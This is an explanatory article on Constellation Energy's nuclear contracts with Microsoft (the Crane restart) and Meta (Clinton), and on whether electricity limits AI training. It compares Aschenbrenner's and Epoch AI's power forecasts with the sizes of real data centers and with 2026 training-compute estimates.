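# Constellation Energy's nuclear deals and the debate over whether electricity limits AI training

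## What did Constellation agree to sell to Microsoft and Meta?

Constellation Energy, a power company based in Baltimore, runs the largest fleet of nuclear reactors in the United States. In September 2024 it signed a contract to reopen a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and sell its output to Microsoft. In June 2025 it signed a contract to sell Meta the output of a running reactor at Clinton, Illinois. Both buyers train AI models in large data centers, and training a bigger model generally takes more chips and therefore more electricity. Some people reasoned that if technology companies were paying to reopen closed reactors, electricity must be close to limiting how far training can grow.

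The Three Mile Island contract covers 835 megawatts (MW) and the Clinton contract 1,121 MW. Megawatts measure the rate at which a reactor makes electricity or a data center uses it. A thousand megawatts is a gigawatt (GW), about the output of one large reactor.

### Crane: reopening a closed reactor

Three Mile Island had two reactors. Unit 2 never ran again after its 1979 accident. Unit 1, a separate plant next door, closed in September 2019 because it could not sell its electricity at a profit. It was still running reliably, at full output 96.3 percent of the time in its last year, according to Constellation's (2024) announcement of the Microsoft deal. At that rate, 835 MW of capacity would produce about 7 million megawatt-hours a year.

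The release came out on 20 September 2024, five years to the day after the closure. In it, Constellation renamed the reactor the Crane Clean Energy Center, after a former chief executive of its old parent company, and announced a 20-year power purchase agreement (PPA) with Microsoft. A PPA is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output at agreed terms. Its main value to a reactor's owner is predictable income. A reactor costs nearly the same to run whatever the price of electricity, so an owner who depends on the daily market loses money through every long stretch of low prices. With a buyer committed for 20 years, the owner can justify spending heavily before the plant generates any electricity.

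Early spending on the restart goes to the turbine, the generator, the main transformer and the cooling and control systems. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* puts the restart at about $1.6 billion, or roughly $1.9 million per megawatt. Constellation (2026) reported in its annual results that the US Department of Energy is backing $1 billion of borrowing for the project with a loan guarantee. The public therefore carries a good part of the risk on a project usually associated with Microsoft.

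Constellation first expected the Crane reactor to be running in 2028. In 2025 PJM, which operates the grid serving 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, approved an early request to reconnect the plant, and Constellation brought its target forward to 2027. For a while in 2026, however, interconnection (the study, approval and construction needed to connect a power plant or data center to the grid) looked likely to delay the plant by years. *Constellation seeks regulator's help for 2027 plant restart*, from World Nuclear News, recounts that a Constellation executive told Reuters that spring that PJM now expected some of the necessary transmission upgrades to take until 2031. The restarted reactor might then have been unable to deliver all of its power for several years.

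To bring Crane to full output sooner, Constellation sought to use grid rights held by Eddystone, its oil- and gas-burning plant near Philadelphia. Two 380 MW units there were due to close in 2025 and have stayed open only under emergency orders from the US energy secretary. They held capacity interconnection rights, which let a plant count toward the supply that PJM lines up in advance for times of high demand. On 31 March 2026 Constellation asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, for a waiver to move 760 MW of those rights to Crane. It argued that the Eddystone units could keep generating, and so obey the emergency orders, without the rights. FERC agreed on 1 June. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026), the commission found that the transfer could "potentially" raise the amount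 Crane can deliver in the interim and let it operate fully before the end of 2030. The finding does not guarantee full output in 2027, and the transmission upgrades still have to be built.

Licensing has gone more smoothly. An owner that has certified to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that a reactor has shut permanently cannot restart it without the NRC's approval, so Constellation has asked for an exemption and three license amendments. These would let Crane run until 19 April 2034, when its old license would have expired. Constellation intends to seek a further extension to 2054, which the plan needs because a 20-year contract starting in 2027 would outlast the old license by about 13 years. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported that by late September 2026 the NRC had finished its environmental review and found no significant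 impact. Constellation told the same outlet that the work was ahead of schedule.

Everyone involved now expects the plant to start generating power in 2027, but they differ on when in the year. The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026) reports that NRC officials told a public meeting in July that the plant was on track to generate power by mid-2027. Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, expected it to do so in the second half of the year.

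There is some reason to be cautious about these dates. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, as Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) noted in October. Three US plants are trying to restart. The one furthest along, Palisades in Michigan, began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that a restart involves a lot to keep track of but is relatively straightforward. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry's safety standards, said that owners could restore such plants if they spent enough on safety, but that they are not doing so now.

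### Clinton: keeping a running reactor open

Clinton's single reactor started commercial operation in 1987, lost money for years, and was due to close in 2017. It stayed open after Illinois passed a law that paid nuclear plants for each unit of carbon-free electricity they made. These payments, called zero emission credits, are funded by charges to electricity customers and end for Clinton in mid-2027.

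The Meta contract then takes over, in June 2027. Constellation (2025) announced it on 3 June 2025 as a 20-year PPA for the plant's output and described it as a market-based arrangement that "essentially replaces" the state program. The company also promised a 30 MW uprate, a modification that lets an existing reactor produce more power. In December 2025 the NRC renewed Clinton's license for 20 years, to 2047. Constellation's *NRC Renews Operating Licenses for Clinton & Dresden* (2025) put the total cost of planned upgrades at Clinton and Dresden, another Illinois plant, at $370 million.

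Both companies argue that keeping Clinton open is as good as building new clean generation. Meta (2025) wrote that keeping an existing plant open has "the same positive effect" as adding new clean energy to the grid, and Dominguez made the same case in Constellation's release. That is true only if Clinton would otherwise have closed, which its near-closure in 2017 and the end of its subsidy make believable. But Constellation had applied to renew the plant's license in 2024, the year before it announced any deal with Meta (World Nuclear News, *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal*). An owner set on closing a reactor does not usually do that, although it may do so to keep its options open while it looks for a buyer. Nobody outside the company can say what it would have done without a buyer.

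Even on the generous view, the contract prevents the loss of existing supply. Homes and businesses in Illinois were using Clinton's electricity before June 2025 and will still be using it after June 2027. A data center that opens in the region in the meantime adds demand, and apart from the uprate, the deal adds no supply to meet it.

### Where the electricity goes

Both plants feed the public grid, where the output of every generator mixes and flows to whoever is drawing power. No cable runs from either reactor to a data center, and Microsoft's and Meta's data centers get their electricity from the grid just as they did before. (The next section covers Amazon's campus beside a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, which has a different arrangement.)

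The buyers match their electricity use with clean generation. A company adds up the megawatt-hours its data centers used over some period, secures an equal amount of clean generation elsewhere, and counts one against the other in its climate accounts. According to the Crane release, Microsoft will buy the plant's energy to help match what its data centers in PJM use. This is a fairly tight form of matching, since the reactor and the data centers at least share a grid. But PJM stretches across 13 states, and the release does not specify any particular data center.

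Meta's purchase is tied even more loosely to the plant's electricity. According to the June 2025 release, Meta is buying the plant's "clean energy attributes", meaning the right to claim the generation as its own in its clean-energy accounts. This detail appears below a headline about a deal for nuclear energy and a first sentence about the plant's output. Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA*, a law firm's summary, accordingly classes the contract as a virtual PPA, which is settled in money and clean-energy credits while the plant's electricity still flows to the grid and not to the buyer's site.

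The usual virtual PPA works like a price guarantee. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two sides agree on $70 per megawatt-hour. The plant still sells its electricity in the regional market. If the market price is $50, the buyer pays the plant's owner $20, and if it is $90, the owner pays the buyer $20. The owner ends up with $70 either way. The buyer receives no electricity, but gets a credit for each megawatt-hour to set against its own consumption. Constellation and Meta have not disclosed their price, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the Clinton contract follows this pattern.

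This matters to the debate over AI because a company with land, chips and a building but no grid connection could sign a virtual PPA for a whole reactor and still be unable to run its servers. It would have to get the connection separately, from the local utility and grid operator. Clinton is in the grid run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), in the zone that covers central and southern Illinois, rather than in neighboring PJM.

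Neither company's announcement says that the power will be used to train AI models rather than for a data center's other work, and neither assigns it to a training cluster, the connected chips on which a company trains a model. Microsoft's vice president of energy, Bobby Hollis, called the Crane agreement a milestone in the company's efforts "to help decarbonize the grid" and tied it to Microsoft's pledge to become carbon negative. The release mentions data centers and the digital economy but never artificial intelligence. Meta's statement the following June opens with AI, and its head of global energy, Urvi Parekh, said that clean, reliable energy was "necessary to continue advancing our AI ambitions". But the statement says only that the nuclear energy will support Meta's "operations in the region".

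### How much of the supply is new

Together the contracts cover 1,956 MW. Less than half of that is power the grid did not already have when the companies signed.

| Plant | Covered by the contract | Already on the grid at signing | New to the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | 835 MW | 0 MW | 835 MW |
| Clinton | 1,121 MW | about 1,091 MW | 30 MW |
| Total | 1,956 MW | about 1,091 MW | 865 MW |

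The 1,121 MW in the Clinton row almost certainly includes the 30 MW increase that both announcements list beside it. Foley & Lardner and Nuclear News' *NRC grants Clinton and Dresden license renewals* (2025) both give the existing plant's capacity as 1,092 MW. Adding 30 MW makes 1,122 MW, which matches the announced figure to within rounding.

The two deals can add at most 865 MW, and 835 MW of that depends on Crane restarting and the grid being able to carry its full output. PJM's count of the supply it can call on at times of high demand may rise by much less than 835 MW, because the Eddystone transfer moves 760 MW of existing capacity status from an old plant to Crane without creating any. The size of the increase depends on whether one counts the Eddystone units as part of that supply or as plants that should have closed in 2025.

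Constellation has continued to sell the output of plants that already run. In the second quarter of 2026, it signed contracts for about 920 MW of nuclear power, all but 30 MW of it from existing generation. A later agreement with Google would add new supply. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* describes a $4.3 billion deal to get 890 MW from upgraded equipment, slightly more than the new supply Crane and Clinton would provide together.

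## What did Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI say about power, and did they cite these deals?

Neither cited the deals, because both published before Constellation announced them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays forecasting very fast AI progress, in June 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI's growth, published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that August. Constellation announced its contract with Microsoft for the Crane plant in September 2024 and its contract with Meta for the Clinton plant in June 2025.

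### The nuclear plant they did mention

Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a contract for up to 960 MW of the plant's 2.5 GW. Aschenbrenner mentions the purchase in one sentence of *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, his chapter on computing and power. He lists it with Meta's purchase of 350,000 Nvidia chips and a rumored cluster in Kuwait as signs that companies were building at the scale he predicted. Epoch AI uses the contract as the low end of its 1 to 5 GW range for the largest campuses likely by 2030, and also treats the dispute over the contract as a sign that spare generating capacity is scarce.

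Susquehanna was a better example for their purposes than Crane or Clinton would have been. The campus adjoins the plant and could take power directly from it, so Amazon could run chips on the electricity it had bought.

Two utilities argued that this direct supply avoided the shared costs of the grid, and they wanted to hold Amazon to the 300 MW it was already buying. FERC rejected the larger arrangement in November 2024. According to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, FERC ruled on narrow technical grounds and left the general question of direct supply open. The paper treats that question as important because many other nuclear plants in PJM could try the same thing. When a running reactor switches from the grid to a data center, other customers lose its supply as suddenly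 as if the plant had closed, and nobody has to build a replacement.

In June 2025, Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen Energy, agreed on a larger contract, for up to 1,920 MW, under which the electricity travels over the grid instead. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers beside power plants. Amazon's deal now looks much more like Constellation's than it did when Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI cited it.

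### Aschenbrenner: 100 GW for one cluster

The computation used in the largest AI training runs had been growing by a factor of roughly 3.2 a year, or tenfold every two years. Aschenbrenner started from the cluster OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022 and projected what the biggest cluster would look like if that growth continued.

| Year | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power | His comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
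| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading chip when Aschenbrenner wrote. He calculated the power column by multiplying the chip column by a round 1 kilowatt. An H100 itself draws 700 watts, and SemiAnalysis put the figure closer to 1,400 watts including cooling, networking and storage. Aschenbrenner expected limited efficiency gains, and he thought even an unexpected breakthrough would leave power use unchanged, because companies would use the gain to do more computation.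 He called all of these numbers rough back-of-the-envelope calculations.

Aschenbrenner wrote that power was "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply, ahead of chips. He said the country had little spare capacity, long-term contracts had locked up much of what existed, and a new gigawatt-class reactor takes about a decade to build. Total US generation had grown barely 5 percent in ten years, and securing 10 GW for a 2028 cluster was already a favorite topic in San Francisco, he wrote. If he was right, one would expect deals like Crane, because a buyer who can't find a gigawatt of spare supply would pay to bring back an old plant. That is presumably why people connect the deal to his argument.

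Aschenbrenner called power the biggest constraint but argued that the United States could remove it with natural gas, which makes this part of his argument fit the nuclear deal less well. The shale fields around Pennsylvania were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate just under 150 GW continuously, or 250 GW in more efficient combined-cycle plants. Fueling the 100 GW cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, which forty rigs, each drilling three wells a month, could finish in ten months. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, and a combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build. He thought the real obstacles were self-imposed, such as climate commitments, slow permitting and the regulation of transmission lines. He concluded that the power constraint "can, must, and will be solved".

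Aschenbrenner conceded that turbines would be harder to supply than the gas itself, but he seems to have underestimated how much harder. By March 2025, CSIS was reporting that turbine order books stretched past 2028, so a project ordering a turbine then was unlikely to be running before 2030. His two-year figure holds for a buyer who already has a place in the queue.

### Epoch AI: 6 GW for one run

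Epoch AI asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, a frontier run in 2030 would take 2e29 FLOP, or 2 followed by 29 zeros arithmetic operations. The researchers estimated its power needs by extrapolating from a run whose details were public.

Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s. Epoch AI allowed 1,700 watts for each chip, including its share of the supporting hardware and cooling, which comes to 27 MW. The run took 4e25 FLOP, so the 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. It would need much less than 5,000 times the power, for three reasons:

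- Chips do more work per watt every year. The improvement since 2010 has averaged about 28 percent a year, which gives a factor of 4 by 2030.
- Developers were moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training. The arithmetic is less precise and takes about half the power, a factor of 2.
- Training runs were getting about 20 percent longer each year, which spreads the work over more time, a factor of 3.

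Multiplied together, these make 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 208, and 208 times 27 MW is a little under 6 GW. (Longer runs save power without saving energy. A run that lasts three times as long at a third of the power uses the same amount of electricity, but its developer has to find fewer gigawatts at any one time.)

The researchers then estimated how much power the best-supplied American developer could use for a single training run. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024 and would have about 90 GW by 2030 if they grew 15 percent a year. Ordinary internet and cloud services would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. A company with a third of the AI capacity, using 80 percent of its share for one run, would have about 8 GW spread over many sites. That is enough for the 6 GW run, but the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW. A single campus would probably reach 1 to 5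 GW, and 5 GW would be enough if the run lasted more than 300 days.

Epoch AI also estimated the limits set by chip manufacturing, training data and the delays that build up as chips wait for one another. It concluded that power was the constraint "likely to bind first", followed by chips. Its main finding was that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. If developers tried to go further, they would probably run short of electricity before they ran short of chips, whose supply the researchers thought could support about 9e29 FLOP.

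Epoch AI also made its supply estimate deliberately cautious by using existing forecasts from utilities and analysts and assuming that nobody would build faster. It thought that a developer willing to pay for new power stations and plan three to five years ahead could get significantly more power. Like Aschenbrenner, the researchers looked mainly to gas and solar for quick additions. They noted that no full-scale nuclear plant was under construction in the United States.

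### Why the two figures differ so much

Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 GW is about 17 times Epoch AI's 6 GW, though both are for 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4. Nearly all of the gap comes from their different assumptions about hardware.

Aschenbrenner's cluster has 100 million H100-equivalents, about five times the almost 20 million that Epoch AI thought would be enough for its run. Epoch AI's number is lower largely because its run would last longer and use 8-bit arithmetic. Aschenbrenner also allowed 1 kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, about 3.3 times the roughly 300 watts that Epoch AI's figures imply. Epoch AI's figure is lower because newer chips should deliver an H100's worth of computing on much less power. Together, these differences make Aschenbrenner's power estimate about 17 times Epoch AI's.

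Epoch AI has the better case on efficiency. It used a trend measured over 14 years, while Aschenbrenner used one round number for every row of his table, which implies that a chip bought in 2030 would need as much power for the same work as one bought in 2022. But Aschenbrenner was estimating the size of the cluster a company would build, including what it needs for experiments and failed runs, while Epoch AI fixed the size of one run in advance and estimated how much power it would draw. Epoch AI's calculation therefore can't show whether Aschenbrenner was right that companies would use any efficiency gain for more computation.

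### What Epoch AI has written since

In August 2025 Epoch AI returned to the question in a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry. *Scaling Intelligence* (EPRI, 2025) forecasts power demand. Epoch AI's summary gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest individual training runs in 2030, so the earlier 6 GW figure is near the bottom of the range.

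The range reaches so high partly because the researchers now doubted that training runs could keep getting longer at the old pace. Many already lasted more than 100 days, and a developer who ties up a cluster for a year may finish with a model built on outdated methods. If runs stop getting longer and computation keeps growing, developers need more power at once. The researchers acknowledged that developers might also accept slower growth in computation. In the summary, they added that they did not model supply limits in detail and that this much growth in power may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end of the range.

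That December, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI published "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?" in the institute's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page lists its subtitle as "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". Posts in the newsletter give their authors' opinions, not necessarily the institute's.

By July 2026 the institute's general guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), was optimistic too. Ostrovsky writes that US generation will "probably" keep up with data centers. Companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, and they can install gas turbines quickly, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. Ostrovsky expects that frontier training could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. No single US power plant can generate that much,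 so developers might link several sites. Ostrovsky acknowledges that utilities could fall behind, which could lead to shortages. If the trend continues, all US AI data centers together could need 100 GW by 2030, the amount Aschenbrenner had assigned to one cluster.

Epoch AI's view has changed less than these titles suggest. In 2024 its researchers already expected training to keep growing through 2030, and the main change since then is in how much they worry about power. Neither the 2025 summary nor the 2026 guide mentions Constellation. Ostrovsky lists gas turbines, solar panels and batteries as ways to add supply, but not reactors.

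### Who did bring in Constellation

Few writers have connected Constellation to the debate over whether electricity limits AI training. Those few mention Crane, mostly to make a point about how to finance or build power plants.

In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown US officials a document on the benefits of building 5 GW data centers in various states. Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, told Bloomberg he had heard that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking about five to seven of them. A post on an online forum compared the report with Aschenbrenner's forecast of a 100 GW, trillion-dollar cluster. Using the cost of clusters at the time, the writer calculated that a trillion dollars would buy about 37 GW, or roughly seven 5 GW sites. The writer still thought 100 GW was reasonable once other companies, and the data centers that serve finished models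 to users, were counted. The post uses Dominguez's remark only as evidence of demand and does not discuss either of Constellation's contracts. The evidence is weak, because he was repeating what he had heard and had electricity to sell.

A week after the Crane contract was announced, Cy McGeady of CSIS discussed what it meant for new reactors in *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable*. Microsoft was reportedly paying close to $100 per megawatt-hour, about what the Department of Energy thought electricity from a newly built reactor would cost. McGeady argued that if technology companies would pay that much, the obstacle to new reactors was the risk of cost overruns rather than price. The most recent US project, at Vogtle in Georgia, had gone $17 billion over budget. McGeady proposed that the federal government take on some of the overrun risk, and noted that restarting closed reactors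 could add little more capacity.

McGeady was also the lead author of the 2025 CSIS paper, which OpenAI funded and which does make the strong claim that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing. The paper bases this claim on waits of up to seven years for a power supply in Northern Virginia and the lack of spare capacity nationally, rather than on Crane. It cites Crane as one of the few ways to get more nuclear power before 2030. Crane is suitable because grid planners can count on nearly all of a reactor's output at peak demand, and because the plant is fairly close to Northern Virginia's data centers. But the paper lists only two other candidates for a restart, Palisades in Michigan (800 MW) and Duane Arnold in Iowa (600 MW), and describes every other retired reactor as too far dismantled. The three plants total about 2.2 GW, well short of Epoch AI's figure of 6 GW for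 one training run.

Another Washington think tank, the Institute for Progress (IFP), also considers a lack of dependable power the main obstacle to multi-gigawatt clusters. In the third part of its series *Compute in America*, it uses Three Mile Island as an example of where a power purchase agreement (PPA) works well, because the technology is proven and the premium Microsoft agreed to pay over the market price is small compared with its other costs. A PPA does less for an untried design. A group of Utah utilities had agreed to buy power from NuScale's small reactors, but the project collapsed when its costs rose. IFP wants technology companies to invest up front in new kinds of plant, with government help, instead of only promising to buy the output.

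Lynette Bye's *Asterisk* article, *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, comes closest to connecting the Three Mile Island deal to the forecasts. Bye takes Epoch AI's 6 GW as the demand to meet and considers the possible power sources one by one. Reopening Three Mile Island looks cheap compared with building a new plant, but perhaps as few as three other sites could reopen. Bye concludes that natural gas is the most likely main source for a 5 GW data center. Aschenbrenner had already reached the same conclusion without drawing on the deal.

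*A practical breakdown of the AI power situation* (2025), Technically's explainer for general readers, gives the popular view that AI has outgrown the grid and that the revival of Three Mile Island is the result. It promises to explain why the plant "is back in action after a 50 year hiatus", but Unit 1 had been closed for six years at that point and had not restarted.

Clinton is nearly absent from this discussion, partly because the CSIS, IFP and *Asterisk* pieces all came out before Meta signed. A Carnegie Endowment paper on technology companies' nuclear deals does cover purchases from running reactors in general. It groups them with restarts as "low-hanging fruit" because both get a buyer power relatively quickly. That is a fair description of Crane, but Clinton's power was already reaching other customers.

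## How does one reactor compare with a frontier training cluster?

Crane's 835 MW is somewhat less than the largest AI data centers can now draw. Clinton's 1,121 MW would nearly cover one of them, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. A single training run usually needs far less power. Even with older chips, Crane could power about 17 runs at once of the size Anthropic used to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

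### Comparing like with like

Analysts usually rank data centers by IT power, which is the power used by the AI chips and the processors, memory and networking around them. A power plant has to supply facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Comparing a reactor's output with a site's IT power therefore overstates how much of the site the reactor could power, typically by 20 to 40 percent.

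Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives IT power for the biggest sites as of November. When Epoch knows which chips a site has installed, it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise, it infers IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. To get facility power, it multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google, and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless it knows more about a particular site. The table applies those multipliers and counts Microsoft among the large cloud companies.

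| Site | IT power | Facility power | In Cranes | In Clintons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI, now part of SpaceX) | 946 MW | about 1,320 MW | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | about 1,150 MW | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft), planned for 2028 | 2,263 MW | about 2,720 MW | 3.3 | 2.4 |

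New Carlisle has the most IT power, but Colossus 2 probably needs more electricity in total. This ranking is uncertain because Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Abilene, that means a facility power of about 820 to 1,620 MW, before allowing for error in the multiplier. Crane could supply just enough power for the site at the low end of that range and about half of what it needs at the high end.

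These figures are also capacities, and a data center doesn't always run at full power. A reactor has to shut down periodically for refueling, and a site that relied on Crane alone would need another source of power during those weeks.

A data center big enough to use all of Crane's output would cost about $25 billion, compared with $1.6 billion to restart the reactor. This estimate is based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which puts the typical cost of a large AI site at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, chips included. The data center might not take any longer to build than the reactor takes to restart, since the sites Epoch AI was tracking needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW.

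Epoch AI's ranking covers how much power these sites can draw but not who supplies it. Large sites generally use the grid, their own generators or both, and companies that generate their own power typically burn natural gas, as Ostrovsky notes. xAI did so at Colossus 1 in Memphis, the predecessor of Colossus 2. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas-fired capacity that developers plan to build for their own data centers. That is more than 200 times Crane's capacity, though plans on this scale often shrink.

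### Aschenbrenner's forecasts against real sites

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026, a cluster of a million H100-equivalents using about 1 GW, was good. New Carlisle now exceeds 1 GW on IT power alone. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and Abilene to reach about a million by November.

Strictly speaking, he was forecasting the size of a cluster, which can differ from the size of a site. A site's owner may divide it among several customers or run many jobs on it at once, so the largest cluster could be smaller than the largest site. It could also be larger, if a developer links several sites. Site data alone can't show how much hardware anyone has used for one model.

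He expected a 10 GW cluster in 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site Epoch AI expects that year, would have a little over a quarter of that, even measured by facility power. The five largest planned sites total about 9.1 GW of IT power, or 11.6 GW of facility power, but they serve several competing developers. One developer would need nearly all of them to assemble a 10 GW cluster.

Somebody could still announce a larger site, since Epoch AI lists a planned data center only once construction has started, and the fastest builders need about a year to reach 1 GW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace continued from New Carlisle's current level, a single site would reach 10 GW in the summer of 2029, about a year after Aschenbrenner's date. Known plans fall short of this trend, which implies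 about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028, when Fairwater should have 2.3 GW.

His forecast looks more accurate for computing power than for electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that the site will have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, half of what he expected for the largest cluster that year. But its projected IT power is only 1,750 MW. Two linked sites of this size would match his 10 million H100-equivalents on about 5 GW of facility power, half of what he expected, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

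A 10 GW cluster would need the output of about 12 reactors the size of Crane. Constellation's whole nuclear fleet, at about 22 GW, could supply two such clusters if it had no other customers.

His 100 GW cluster for 2030 would need about 120 reactors the size of Crane. That is slightly more power than all operating reactors in the United States can produce together (about 97 GW). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports an International Energy Agency count of 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW, about half that of the single cluster.

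### What Crane's output could train

How big a model could a developer train on Crane's full output? The answer depends on three assumptions:

- Each H100 needs 1.7 kilowatts of facility power, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024.
- Each H100 does 4e14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic.
- The run lasts 100 days.

At 1.7 kilowatts per chip, 835 MW could power about 490,000 chips, which together would do about 2e20 useful operations per second. A hundred-day training run (8.64 million seconds) would total about 1.7e27 FLOP.

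A training run of 1e26 FLOP spread over 100 days needs 1.16e19 operations per second. That takes about 29,000 H100s and 49 MW, which is 6 percent of Crane's output.

The same assumptions give about 98 GW for the training run Epoch AI projected for 2030, roughly 16 times Epoch's own estimate, so they can't be used to project far into the future.

The H100 figures are already pessimistic because newer chips use less power for the same computing capacity. Dividing Abilene's IT power by its projected chip count in H100-equivalents and applying the 1.4 multiplier gives about 1.15 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The same calculation for Stargate New Mexico gives 0.48 kilowatts. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed.

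| Hardware | Facility power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents on Crane's output | Computation in 100 days | Power for a 1e26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, on Epoch AI's 2024 allowance | 1.7 kW | 490,000 | 1.7e27 FLOP | 49 MW |
| Abilene, late 2026 | 1.15 kW | 720,000 | 2.5e27 FLOP | 33 MW |
| Stargate New Mexico, planned for late 2028 | 0.48 kW | 1.7 million | 6e27 FLOP | 14 MW |

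The lower rows are rougher estimates than the top one. An H100-equivalent measures peak performance, and developers may get a smaller or larger share of that peak from new chips than from H100s. The New Mexico row also depends on chips Oracle has not yet installed. Still, if the projection is about right, the same reactor could support three and a half times as much training in 2028 as it could have with H100s.

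### How large training runs were in 2026

Developers rarely disclose how much computation they use, so outsiders have had to estimate it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. The next day, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the LessWrong forum, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results.

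By the arithmetic above, each of those models needed less than 50 MW for 100 days. A site with a million H100-equivalents, such as Abilene, could do 1e26 FLOP in about three days. The largest sites have grown as Aschenbrenner predicted, but most of Anthropic's models in 2026 used only a small fraction of the computation such a site could do in 100 days.

Kaplan credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) explains that better models also don't always need a better first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Reinforcement learning can account for gains like these. It uses electricity too, but the 1e26 figure already includes it.

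Kaplan's statement covers only one company, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more, and worked with a figure of 3e26 FLOP for one of them. He guessed that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 would use about 1.5e27 FLOP. Nesov is an outsider, and he had just lowered some of his estimates because of Kaplan's figures. But even a run of 1.5e27 FLOP would need only about 500 MW, or 60 percent of Crane's output, for 100 days on hardware like Abilene's.

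These figures are hard to reconcile with forecasts of 10 GW training runs by 2030. Ostrovsky writes that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. At that rate, runs would grow from 500 MW in early 2027 to 4 GW in early 2030, or from 50 MW in 2026 to only 800 MW in 2030, slightly less than the Crane reactor's output. To reach 10 GW by 2030, developers would have to start devoting a much larger share of their hardware to a single run. They could do that, but there is little sign of it in Anthropic's 2026 models.

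### A run, a campus and a company

AI companies still need a lot of electricity. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and most of that research happens outside the run that produces a finished model. Researchers test ideas on smaller models, abandon some runs halfway and train models they never release. Ostrovsky presents Epoch AI's estimates that final training runs accounted for less than 25 percent of spending on research computing at each of the three developers studied: OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

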